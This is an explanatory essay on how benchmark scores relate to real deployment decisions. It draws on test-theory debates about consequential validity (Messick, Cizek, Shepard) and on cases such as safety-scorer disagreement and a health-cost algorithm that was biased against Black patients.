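# Consequential validity in AI evaluation: choosing benchmarks that match an application's real harms

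## Benchmarks, scores and the claims drawn from them

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring method, used to evaluate and compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers consult them when choosing one. Regulators use them too. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the high-risk class face considerably more obligations (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*). Scores therefore affect people who never see them. In test theory, which psychologists and educational researchers developed around examinations and intelligence tests, consequential validity is the part of a validity judgement that concerns such effects and the values behind a score. Understanding it requires knowing what a benchmark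 consists of and how much its score differs from the conclusions people draw from it.

### The parts of a benchmark

Benchmarks began as an aid to buying computers. Purchasers ran the same program on several machines to see which suited the job. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 1976 the US government was using libraries of mock programs for routine functions such as file management and word processing. Machine learning researchers adopted a similar practice in the 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a "Common Task Framework" for speech recognition and machine translation, with public training data, a shared prediction task for all competitors, and a referee that scored their entries. This allowed researchers who had been getting results twice a year to test an idea every hour.

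*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a modern benchmark into four parts: a problem, a dataset, a metric and a public ranking. In MNIST, a well-known early example, the problem is to name the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. The dataset consists of images with their correct labels. The metric is accuracy, the share of images a model labels correctly, and a leaderboard ranks models by it. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so the leaderboard barely distinguishes between them.

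A benchmark's designers usually care about something broader than the task itself. The designers of GSM8K wanted to learn about "multi-step mathematical reasoning", and they used grade-school arithmetic word problems to represent it, scoring each by whether the final answer matches exactly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 445 language-model benchmarks get from the phenomenon to the task, the metric and the claim. Almost all had weaknesses somewhere in that chain.

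A safety benchmark for language models has two main components, a prompt set (the requests put to the model) and a scorer (everything that turns a response into a score). Exact matching works for arithmetic but not for a request for medical advice or for help with a fraud, because a model can reply in countless ways and nobody has a list of the right ones. The scorer therefore consists of a judge, which is often another language model, along with the judge's instructions, its rubric (the written grading criteria), the scale, and the threshold at which a response counts as unsafe.

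The choice of scorer can matter more than the choice of prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts from the scorers in five safety benchmarks that all derive their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each of 13 open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers graded that answer. For the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the share of answers graded unsafe was as follows.

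| Scorer | What makes an answer count as unsafe | Unsafe rate on the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some level of answer | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | It scores 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | about 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

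One could fairly discount the top figure, which comes from the oldest of the five judge models, but the remaining rates still differ by a factor of almost four. Across all the combinations, swapping scorers changed a model's unsafe rate more than swapping prompt sets did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The tested models are small, and the exact numbers will not carry over to the strongest systems of late 2026. But the spread in the table has little to do with the tested models, because the judges scored identical answers.

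### What an average score estimates

Most benchmark scores are averages. For a model *f* and a test set of *n* items, the average error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ is its correct answer, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and $\ell$ is a rule that assigns an error to each pair of answers. In the simplest case, the error is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. Where no single correct answer exists, the scorer serves as $\ell$ and assigns 1 to a harmful response. A model that gives 15 harmful responses to 500 medical questions has an average error of 0.03, or 3%.

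Taken by itself, that is a fact about 500 questions. People nearly always want to know about questions nobody has asked yet, and for this they treat the average as an estimate of the expected error,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big]$$

which is the error the model would make on average over the whole population of items from which the test items came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together license the step:

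- The test data are independent of the model. Its developers did not train it on the test items, for instance.
- The items are statistically independent draws from one and the same distribution.
- There are enough of them for the average to settle near the expected value.

Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough. Developers break strict independence when they adjust their models after seeing earlier test results. The estimate can still be valid, but its error bounds are wider, so reaching the same confidence takes more items. A random sample from a fixed population can also replace independent draws from a distribution. The number of items needed depends on the precision required. With 15 harmful responses in 500, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 5%, which is narrow enough to distinguish the model from one that fails half the time but too wide to distinguish it from one that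 fails 4% of the time.

The sampling condition is the one that benchmark designers most often neglect. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling of items, and 7.0% relied on it exclusively. Many designers took what was at hand. A benchmark that borrows its questions from a mathematics examination sat without calculators, to take an example from the review, inherits numbers that the examiners picked to keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score on it does not predict how a model copes with larger ones. Just 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. (The review stops at papers from 2024, so practice may have improved.)

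Even with careful sampling, a model's benchmark score may not hold on new data. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure for ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs that drove progress in computer vision, and ran well-known models on the new images. The models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were collected, rather than to years of tuning against the old test, because the gap was smaller for newer models. Whatever the cause, a researcher who wants to know which method is better can tolerate such a drop. It is a bigger problem for anyone whose decision rule (a rule for what to do given a score) depends on the absolute number, such as "deploy only if the failure rate is below 1%".

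*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the 500 medical questions came from a licensing examination, the 3% applies at best to other examination questions, which are worded differently from the questions patients write.

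### Measurement, evaluation, claim and decision

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 3% of medical test questions, someone calls it safe for medicine, and a hospital deploys it. This example contains four separate things, though it is easy to hear them as one finding and its consequence. Salaudeen and colleagues supply most of the terms for distinguishing them.

The measurement is the 3%, a value recorded after applying an instrument. The evaluation is an interpretation of that value in its setting, such as a judgment that 3% is low for questions of this difficulty or lower than the figure for rival models. The claim is that the model is safe for medicine. The decision is an action the hospital takes.

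Each step adds something that the previous one did not contain. Fifteen harmful answers produce the same average whether they give slightly outdated dietary advice or recommend fatal doses, so an evaluation also needs a judgment about how bad the failures are. A claim about "medicine" covers far more than the test questions did. Salaudeen and colleagues count decisions as a type of claim, but there is good reason to separate the two here, because a decision depends on the alternatives as well as on how well the evidence supports a claim. The hospital might accept that the model is safe and still decline it because its existing system is safer. It might also doubt the claim and deploy the model anyway, with a clinician reading every answer before it reaches a patient.

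*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) formalizes the gap between score and decision. A benchmark assigns each possible system some evidence, and a deployment policy assigns each system an action. If two systems produce the same evidence but call for different actions, the benchmark lacks information that the decision needs, and measuring the same thing more accurately will not supply it. For example, two models could both score 3% while one errs mainly on children's doses. A children's hospital would want to treat them differently but could not tell them apart by score. What would justify acting on a score is a separate question that involves the harm from errors and who bears it.

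### Constructs, criteria and validity

The claim "safe for medicine" is about a construct, an abstract property that, like reasoning ability, nobody can observe directly. A criterion is a directly observable outcome that a score is meant to predict, such as the rate of wrong dosing advice once the hospital is using the model. Operationalising a construct means choosing the concrete items, scoring rules and metric that turn it into a number. The hospital used the 500 questions, the rubric for "harmful" and the average. The five scorers in the table above are in effect five operationalisations of unsafe behaviour, and they give five numbers. Designers do not always agree on the construct itself. Of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" among the review's examples.

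A claim about a construct needs more evidence than a claim about a criterion. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Anyone with a linear algebra textbook can check the criterion claim that the system can also solve the book's questions. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is about a construct, and no single check would settle it. So if a score reliably predicts wrong dosing advice, the hospital can use it for that purpose even while theorists disagree about what medical safety is.

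The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of scores for a given use. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation and use of a benchmark's scores, not to the benchmark itself. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A medical benchmark that is sound evidence of which of two models knows more pharmacology may still be poor evidence that either should talk to patients.

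Evaluators divide the question into several kinds of validity:

- Content validity: do the items cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: does the score predict an observable outcome, or agree with an established standard?
- Construct validity: does the score reflect the abstract property in question, and only that property?
- External validity: does the result hold in settings other than the test?

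Raji and colleagues treat construct validity as an external validity issue, while Salaudeen and colleagues separate the two and add consequential validity as a fifth kind, though theorists dispute whether it counts as a kind of validity.

### The buyer's problem

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, counting only those that appeared at six leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found 210 for safety alone. Of these, 170 test for risks that the designers specified in advance, using predetermined triggers such as fixed jailbreak prompts, and 79% reduce safety mainly or wholly to a pass–fail rate. Yu and colleagues object when designers call such a rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. The rate is an observed frequency on chosen prompts and does not account for how often similar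 prompts occur in use.

A hospital, bank or benefits office looking for a benchmark will find plenty, but nearly all of them were built to compare models in general or to advance research. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against it. Academics mostly found public benchmarks adequate for tracking progress, but people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for real decisions, and some had built their own tests. Scores could stop a deployment but were not enough to secure one. The sample is small and the models of 2024 are long out of date, but the complaint was that the tests did not match the work, and stronger models do not fix that.

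The gap between what a benchmark measures and the harms that matter in an application can be large. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) covers six models that a Nigerian financial-technology firm might consider. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 81.8% of legitimate messages from Nigerian banks. Mistral Small, which had a reputation for safe output, produced harmful output at a rate of 99.4% before remediation. Well-known safety benchmarks such as ToxiGen and HarmBench contain no Nigerian banking messages, so a firm that relied on them would have had no warning of either failure. Newer models may handle these messages better, but the same benchmarks could not show it. The entire evaluation cost less than $2.50 in model access fees.

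Public benchmarks can still be useful to a buyer. They are cheap and ready to run, and in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) NIST recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, though it acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. The difficulty is finding relevant ones. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine national governments, advises evaluators to survey the public benchmarks, read test items by hand where possible, and record what each benchmark measures and how that relates to their objective. The search tool described in *BenchBrowser* (2026) can speed up the reading. It takes a plain-language description of a use case and retrieves related items from more than 20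 benchmarks, so a practitioner can see what a suite contains without relying on its description. Both methods require the buyer to describe the intended use first.

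## What consequential validity means and why it is disputed

The idea that a test's effects bear on its validity owes most to Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) condensed a long 1989 handbook chapter into nine pages. In *Samuel Messick's Consequential Validity*, Orton (1998) called Messick's theory the current "received view", though it already had determined opponents.

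### One validity with six aspects

In the 1940s psychologists commonly judged a test by one number, its correlation with an outcome such as job performance. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". The American Psychological Association's first testing standards, in 1954, distinguished four types of validity for different aims of testing, and a 1966 revision reduced them to three: content, criterion-related and construct validity. *Evaluating Test Validity*, by the education researcher Lorrie Shepard (1993), recounts how these types divided people into camps, with one wanting content validity for achievement tests and the other wanting predictive correlations for selection tests.

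Expert judgments of a test's content and correlations with outcomes are each weak evidence alone. Experts may agree that every question is relevant, while test-takers answer in a way the experts never considered. Test scores and an outcome may correlate because both have the same bias. Messick therefore argued for a single validity, construct validity, with everything else serving as evidence for or against it. He defined it as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support people's interpretations of scores and the actions they base on them. Much of the later dispute concerns the part about actions.

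Messick wrote about people taking tests, but he used "score" for any summary of regularities in performance, and he allowed that objects and institutions could be scored too. A language model's failure rate on 500 medical questions is therefore a score in his sense. He distinguished six aspects of construct validity, and the last column below applies them to the hospital considering such a model.

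| Aspect | What evaluators examine | Example for a medical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks are relevant and cover the important parts of the construct | Do the questions include children's doses? |
| Substantive | Whether test-takers really use the processes that the theory assumes | Does the model work out a dose, or recall the item from its training data? |
| Structural | Whether the scoring matches the structure of the construct | Can good dietary advice offset a fatal dose? |
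| Generalizability | Whether scores hold across groups, settings, tasks, occasions and raters | Does the 3% failure rate survive a change of judge? |
| External | Whether scores relate to other measures and outcomes as the theory predicts | Do models with lower rates give less wrong advice in use? |
| Consequential | What values a score carries, and what happens when people act on it | Which patients fare worse if the hospital trusts the score? |

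The structural aspect is easy to neglect. Messick's example is an algebra test that colleges use to place students in courses. A total score lets strength in some skills make up for weakness in others, while separate minimum scores do not, so the two scoring models can send the same student to different courses. Averaging over all the questions in a safety benchmark also lets strong results offset weak ones, often without anyone arguing for that choice.

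Messick did not require every form of evidence in every case. If a small sample rules out a study of outcomes, for instance, evaluators can rely more on the evidence they have, provided they argue convincingly that it justifies the interpretation and use.

### Two ways a score can mislead

According to Messick, a score can fail to reflect its construct in two ways, and every assessment has both problems to some degree. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores vary because of something other than the construct.

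The second fault can push scores in either direction. A history test written in difficult prose gives weak readers scores that are too low for their knowledge of history. Messick called this construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, and it occurs when the format gives clues to the answers or when some test-takers already know the material, such as a familiar reading passage. A model trained on the test items has the same advantage.

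Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If an employer wants to predict performance in a job that requires both historical knowledge and skilled reading, difficult prose in a history test is not a flaw. Messick acknowledged that such cases are contentious. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might look irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet the American mathematics teachers' council counted it as part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Misspelled questions in a medical benchmark would raise a similar dispute, because coping with misspellings is part of answering patients but is irrelevant to a claim about knowledge of pharmacology.

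### The four-cell matrix

Messick crossed two distinctions to show where consequences enter into validity. He separated interpreting a score from using it, and he separated justifying a test by the evidence for what its scores mean from justifying it by consequences, which for him included the values that a score's meaning implies.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidential basis** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility |
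| **Consequential basis** | Construct validity, plus value implications | All of the preceding, plus social consequences |

For the hospital, the top left cell concerns whether the 3% reflects medical safety. The top right cell also covers whether the figure is relevant to the hospital's own patients and whether the benefits of testing outweigh its costs. The bottom right cell adds what happens to patients and staff once the hospital acts on the figure.

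The bottom left cell is the least intuitive because it makes values part of a score's meaning before anyone uses the score. Values enter partly through the name of the construct. Shepard's example is the Gesell School Readiness Screening Test, which American schools used to decide whether children should start kindergarten. Its publisher described it as a measure of "developmental maturity", which suggests that a low score has a biological cause and that the remedy is to wait a year for the child to mature. But a 1971 study found that the test correlated about as strongly with an intelligence test (0.61) as with a set of developmental tasks (0.64), and its items closely resembled those of preschool intelligence tests. If the test had been labelled an intelligence test, the same low score would have led people to ask what the child had had a chance to learn, and perhaps to teach the child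 rather than wait. According to Shepard, comparative studies of the extra year showed no academic benefit and some emotional harm.

Benchmark names can work the same way. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts a response as unsafe if it answers the question to some degree. Calling the result a "safety" score implies that refusing is safe, but a hospital may have good reason to disagree when a patient needs the information.

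### When harm counts against a test

AI researchers sometimes list consequential validity as a separate kind of validity, as Salaudeen and colleagues do. Messick explicitly advised against this. He wanted evaluators to treat consequences as one aspect of construct validity, because the effects of using a test can change how people should interpret its scores.

Messick counted bad effects against the validity of a test's use only when they stem from a fault in the test, such as either of the two above. Both admirers and critics can overlook this restriction. When an accurate test reveals a real difference and people suffer from what others do about it, he classed the harm as a problem of social policy.

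Suppose a benefits office chooses a model to find ineligible claims because it had a low error rate on a benchmark. If all the benchmark's claims were in fluent English, and the model then wrongly rejects people who write English poorly, the harm comes from construct underrepresentation. The score overstated how accurate the model would be on the office's real claims. Now suppose the benchmark covered every kind of claimant and the model performs exactly as its score indicated. It correctly identifies families who are ineligible under the rules, and they lose their income. That harm may be worse, but no improvement to the benchmark would prevent it. Objections to it should go to the people who wrote the eligibility rules or decided to enforce them by machine.

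A desirable result does not make a score accurate, either. Some American employers and agencies adjusted test scores for minority groups to produce fairer outcomes. Messick held that such adjustments, whatever good they do, distort the meaning of the construct as the test originally measured it, and that psychologists should keep them distinct from valid measurement.

An evaluator must still look at harms whose cause is unknown. Messick asked for evidence about intended and unintended effects, both short-term and long-term, because only investigation can show which of them come from the test. He also wanted evaluators to try to anticipate effects, with "some trepidation" about the difficulty of forecasting, so that they would know what to monitor. One of his methods was to compare a proposed use with alternatives. For example, an employer who wants a productive workforce might train people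 instead of selecting them by test, and comparing the two plans shows the values behind each.

Messick worried most about scores that are too low, because in education a bad score usually hurts the person who takes the test. In AI evaluation, a model takes the benchmark but patients and claimants bear the consequences, and a score that is too high endangers them more than one that is too low. Construct-irrelevant easiness therefore deserves more attention in AI evaluation than Messick's paper gives it.

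### The case for separating meaning from use

In 1997, one issue of *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice* carried four articles on the disagreement. In "Consequential validity: Right concern – wrong concept", James Popham argued that the effects of testing matter but that "validity" is the wrong heading for them. Messick was still discussing the sources of the controversy in *Test Validity* (1998).

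William Mehrens, writing in the same issue as Popham, used the example of a man with a raised reading on a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. If the man then had a botched operation, that would not show that the test had been wrong. Mehrens thought it unwise to confuse how accurately the reading indicates cancer with the consequences of any treatment that follows.

How doctors treat patients after a blood test for cancer does not change the concentration the test measured, but it can change the threshold above which they should call that concentration "raised". A lower threshold catches more cancers but also produces more false alarms. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a view of how bad each error is, which depends on what doctors do next. The same reasoning applies to safety scorers, which also have thresholds.

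Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden proposed a much narrower definition in 2004, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They accepted that calling a test valid in this sense does not imply that it is reliable, predicts anything well or is free of bias. Those are separate properties, and "overall quality" might be a name for them all.

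The most developed objection comes from Gregory Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), which argues that Messick's definition combines two separate questions: "What do these scores mean?" and "Should these test scores be used for X?" For example, evidence that a school-leaving examination in biology matches the curriculum supports reading a high score as knowledge of biology, but it does not settle whether a pupil who fails should be denied a diploma. If the examination turned out to make more pupils stay in school, that would be a reason to use it, but not evidence that its questions match the curriculum. Evidence on one question cannot make up for a lack of evidence on the other. Cizek concludes that nobody can combine the two into the single judgment Messick called for, and observes that nobody has done so.

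He wants to keep the second question and calls its answer "justification", which needs four kinds of evidence: the consequences of testing, its costs, the alternatives, and fairness to those affected. Accurate score meaning is necessary for justifying a use but never sufficient. He looks to programme evaluation, the field that assesses whether social programmes work, for methods because its practitioners already know how to identify the people affected and weigh costs against benefits. Without such methods, he warns, the loudest or best-funded groups decide how tests are used.

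Cizek admits one exception, which he illustrates with a case from the industrial psychologist Robert Guion. Men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line fixed very close to them. This suited the women, whose arms were shorter on average, but left the men too cramped to move fast. The men's higher failure rate was a consequence of the test that exposed a fault in it: arm length was affecting a score that was supposed to reflect packing speed. Cizek calls this an experiment but gives no figures, though his argument doesn't depend on them. Shepard calls it an example, citing a 1974 paper by Guion rather than the 1980 address that Cizek cites.

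Cizek insists that even in the golf ball case, the consequence did not change the accuracy of a properly limited inference, namely that women were faster packers under those conditions. He also considers such cases rare. But Messick counted a bad effect against validity in exactly this kind of case, because the men's failure came from construct-irrelevant variance. Cizek and Messick agree about the facts of the case and about the fault. Their remaining disagreement is partly about how often bad outcomes reveal a flaw in the test, which is an empirical question. Cizek's judgment that they rarely do may suit an established examination with decades of research behind it better than a new benchmark, whose faults may first show up in use.

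### The case for keeping them together

Shepard has defended the broader view for decades, and her 1993 review compares validation to the approval of a new drug. Scientists must investigate a drug's side effects as well as its intended effects before it is released for general use. A test that is said to improve decisions should meet a similar standard, including evidence that the decisions do improve.

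Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, answers Cizek and Borsboom. Against Cizek, she argues that a test's use shapes what its scores mean from the start, because developers design tests for a purpose. A reading test for comparing school systems needs content that is fair to all of them, and one for placing pupils needs to be most precise around the cut-off score. The studies that Cizek assigns to score meaning also depend on use. To check a test against "the curriculum", a researcher must know whether the test will track progress towards new standards or decide diplomas for pupils taught under the old ones.

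Shepard objects to Borsboom and colleagues' narrow definition of validity because test scores can have more than one cause. Scores on an intelligence test, for example, may depend on practice with similar questions as well as on intelligence. Hardly any test in the social sciences would be valid if the attribute being measured had to account for all the variation in scores, yet requiring it to account for only some would make even a badly contaminated test valid. Shepard regards separating these causes as part of validation, whereas the narrow definition leaves bias to be studied separately under another name.

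Shepard also thinks it is too late to narrow the meaning of "validity". Measurement experts taught judges, officials and parents to rely on the word when tests decide people's futures, and those audiences take it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to fill its better jobs. The tests disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company had no evidence that the tests related to job performance. The court held that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", so measuring intelligence accurately would not have been enough. Shepard says it would be a "bait-and-switch tactic" to call a test valid while privately meaning only that it measures something.

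Shepard excludes some questions from validity, including the price of a test and whether a school district can afford enough computers to run it. If pupils score badly because they have never used the computer interface, however, that is a validity problem. In 1993 she also excluded pure value choices, such as whether every pupil should follow an academic curriculum. But researchers can check a claim that a remedial class helps the pupils a test sends there, and Shepard considers that check part of validation.

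This goes further than Messick's restriction seems to allow. Shepard cites a 1982 panel of the US National Research Council, which Messick helped to lead, on the large numbers of minority children and boys in special classes for pupils with intellectual disabilities. The panel decided that an assessment should help move a child towards suitable educational goals. Shepard concluded that no test was valid for placing children in classes that did not help them, however well it measured their current abilities. One could object that poor teaching is the fault of policy, not the test. The two positions are compatible if one separates the harm from the claim made about the score. An intelligence score can be accurate even if the class is useless, but a useless class refutes the claim that the score identifies children who will benefit from it. Messick's matrix covers this under utility.

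Michael Kane, another leading validity theorist, offers a way to organise all this evidence. In his argument-based approach, an evaluator writes down every assumption between a score and the decision it is supposed to support, then tests the doubtful ones. Kane worked through the algebra placement test in 1992 and found seven assumptions:

1. The calculus course makes heavy use of certain algebra skills.
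2. The test covers those skills.
3. Scores hold across different items, markers and occasions.
4. No systematic error biases them.
5. The college has a suitable measure of success in calculus.
6. The remedial course teaches the missing skills effectively.
7. Students who are already strong in algebra would gain little from the remedial course.

Cizek's question about meaning roughly covers the second, third and fourth claims. The sixth and seventh claims are about consequences, and a college that never checked those two would have no grounds for sending anyone to the remedial course. Shepard points out that no number of studies supporting the first three claims can make up for missing evidence on the fifth and sixth.

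That is very close to Cizek's own point that evidence about meaning cannot stand in for evidence about use. His complaint that synthesis is impossible is fair if synthesis means combining everything into one overall grade. Kane's argument does not require such a grade. It fails if an essential assumption fails, and an evaluator can report which one. Cizek also complains that nobody has ever produced an integrated judgment. Shepard replies that he should look for one in programmes of research rather than in a single publication. She names several such programmes, including a National Research Council study of a test battery that employment services used to refer job-seekers, but concedes that complete cases are scarce.

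### What the Standards say

The main professional authority is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint publication of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition defines validity much as the council's glossary does, as the degree to which evidence and theory support "the interpretations of test scores for ...".

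Both camps can find support in this definition, because it refers to interpretations, which suits Cizek, but to interpretations for a use, which suits Shepard. Cizek considers it a continuation of Messick's confusion. Shepard reads it as a single idea that can't be split into successive steps, and she values it partly because a joint committee reached it after two rounds of review by dozens of organisations. She argues that anyone who departs from it owes the public an explanation. The wording has been fairly stable, though the 1999 edition referred to interpretations "entailed by" proposed uses and the 2014 edition refers to interpretations "for" proposed uses.

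The 2014 edition lists five sources of validity evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Cizek accepts the first four and would move the fifth to justification. *Evidence based on Consequences of Testing*, a set of presentation notes from NAGB, the board that oversees the US national school assessment, describes consequences as the most controversial source in the 1999 edition. The rationale in that edition was that people give tests because they expect some benefit, so validation should indicate whether that benefit occurs.

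Kane wrote in 2009 that the profession could move some of these issues to another heading, but it would then have to reformulate much of its standard advice to test developers and users. Cizek answers that it should do so, as astronomers rewrote their textbooks after Copernicus.

A committee of 16 people, chosen by the sponsors from nearly 200 nominations, is revising the Standards (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). In April 2026 the committee was still at work, and AERA and NCME were using sessions at their annual meetings to present proposed changes and invite comments. The announcement for the session on test development, scoring and documentation mentions "major changes" to those chapters but not the definition of validity. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that members who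 responded asked for coverage of machine learning and automation, so AI may get more attention in the next edition.

### What turns on the dispute

Newton and Shaw (2016), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*, treat the dispute as one about vocabulary, and to a large extent it is. The main disputants all think an institution must ask how a test will affect people before adopting it. They disagree about whether evidence of those effects counts as evidence about validity, though the camps are less uniform than their labels suggest.

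| Evidence | Messick | Cizek | Shepard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the scores | Validity | Score meaning | Validity |
| Effects of using the test | Part of validation; harm counts against validity if a test fault causes it | Justification of use | Validity, where the effects bear on what the test should achieve |
| Cost of testing | Part of utility, so within validity | Justification of use | Outside validity |

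A hospital would collect much the same information whichever column it used to evaluate its model. But if it announces that its safety benchmark is "valid", a specialist who follows Borsboom may take this to mean that safety has some causal influence on the score, while patients will take it to mean that they can trust the model. The hospital can avoid this ambiguity by stating separately what the score shows about the model and why that is good enough for this use.

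What the word "validity" covers may also influence which studies get done. Pamela Moss at first reserved it for interpretation, but changed her mind partly because she feared that leaving consequences out would make them seem less important. Cizek fears that putting interpretation and use under one heading lets developers neglect justifying a test's use, because nobody has worked out standards for doing so. Shepard's findings support both concerns. She found schools relying on readiness tests without evidence that the placements helped, even though the validity theory of the time already required such evidence, and researchers who did study the placements did not think their work bore on the tests' validity.

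The disagreement that matters most in practice is about what to investigate first. Cizek would first establish what the scores mean and examine their use mainly afterwards, because he considers it reckless to act on scores whose meaning is unclear. Shepard observes that investigations done in that order typically never reach consequences. She would start with what the testing is supposed to achieve and focus on the assumptions that matter most to that aim. Her order is better for a buyer with money for only one or two studies. Otherwise, a hospital might pay to refine its estimate of a model's pharmacological knowledge and never learn whether clinicians catch the model's remaining errors. Cizek's warning still applies to claims about constructs, but it applies less to a score that a hospital uses only to predict wrong dosing advice.

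## From a benchmark score to a deployment decision

Machine learning researchers took up consequential validity through their work on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) traced many unfair outcomes to the way software measures properties that nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its designers often substitute something they can count. Jacobs and Wallach wanted computer scientists to check such substitutions as social scientists do, and they listed seven aspects of construct validity to check. The last is consequential validity, which they took from Messick. To assess it, an evaluator has to work out how using the measurements changes the world, and then answer the question "What world do we wish to live in?"

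One rule is that nobody should use a measurement in a context where doing so would compromise values that people want to uphold, even if the measurement is perfectly accurate. For example, a person's standing height is a good guide to how high to put a kitchen counter, unless that person uses a wheelchair.

### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems, for example, run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra nursing and easier appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the systems use software to identify the patients who would benefit most. Developers assume these are the patients with the greatest needs, and many use predicted future costs as a proxy for need.

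*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product of this kind, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

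The software predicted cost well. At the median score, patients' subsequent care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because unequal access meant that Black patients received less care. The software's cost predictions therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients.

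To see how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
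| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and the models differ by less than five percentage points in the costs and illnesses they capture, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own national data. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84% on one measure.

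The software scored patients, but the case also includes something close to a benchmark, a study that scored the software itself. Hileman and Steele (2016), in *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, compared products of this type for the Society of Actuaries. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the comparison covered the ten most widely used products, including the one they studied, and judged accuracy by how well each predicted cost. It was therefore the wrong ranking for a health system that wanted to find patients in need, however carefully the actuaries had compiled it.

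### Two meanings of the term

Jacobs and Wallach's discussion of the consequences of using measurements leaves little room for confusion, because using the risk score means using the deployed system that produces it. A benchmark, by contrast, measures a model, which affects patients when it is deployed. AI researchers use "consequential validity" for both the effects of using the benchmark and the effects of deploying the system it scored.

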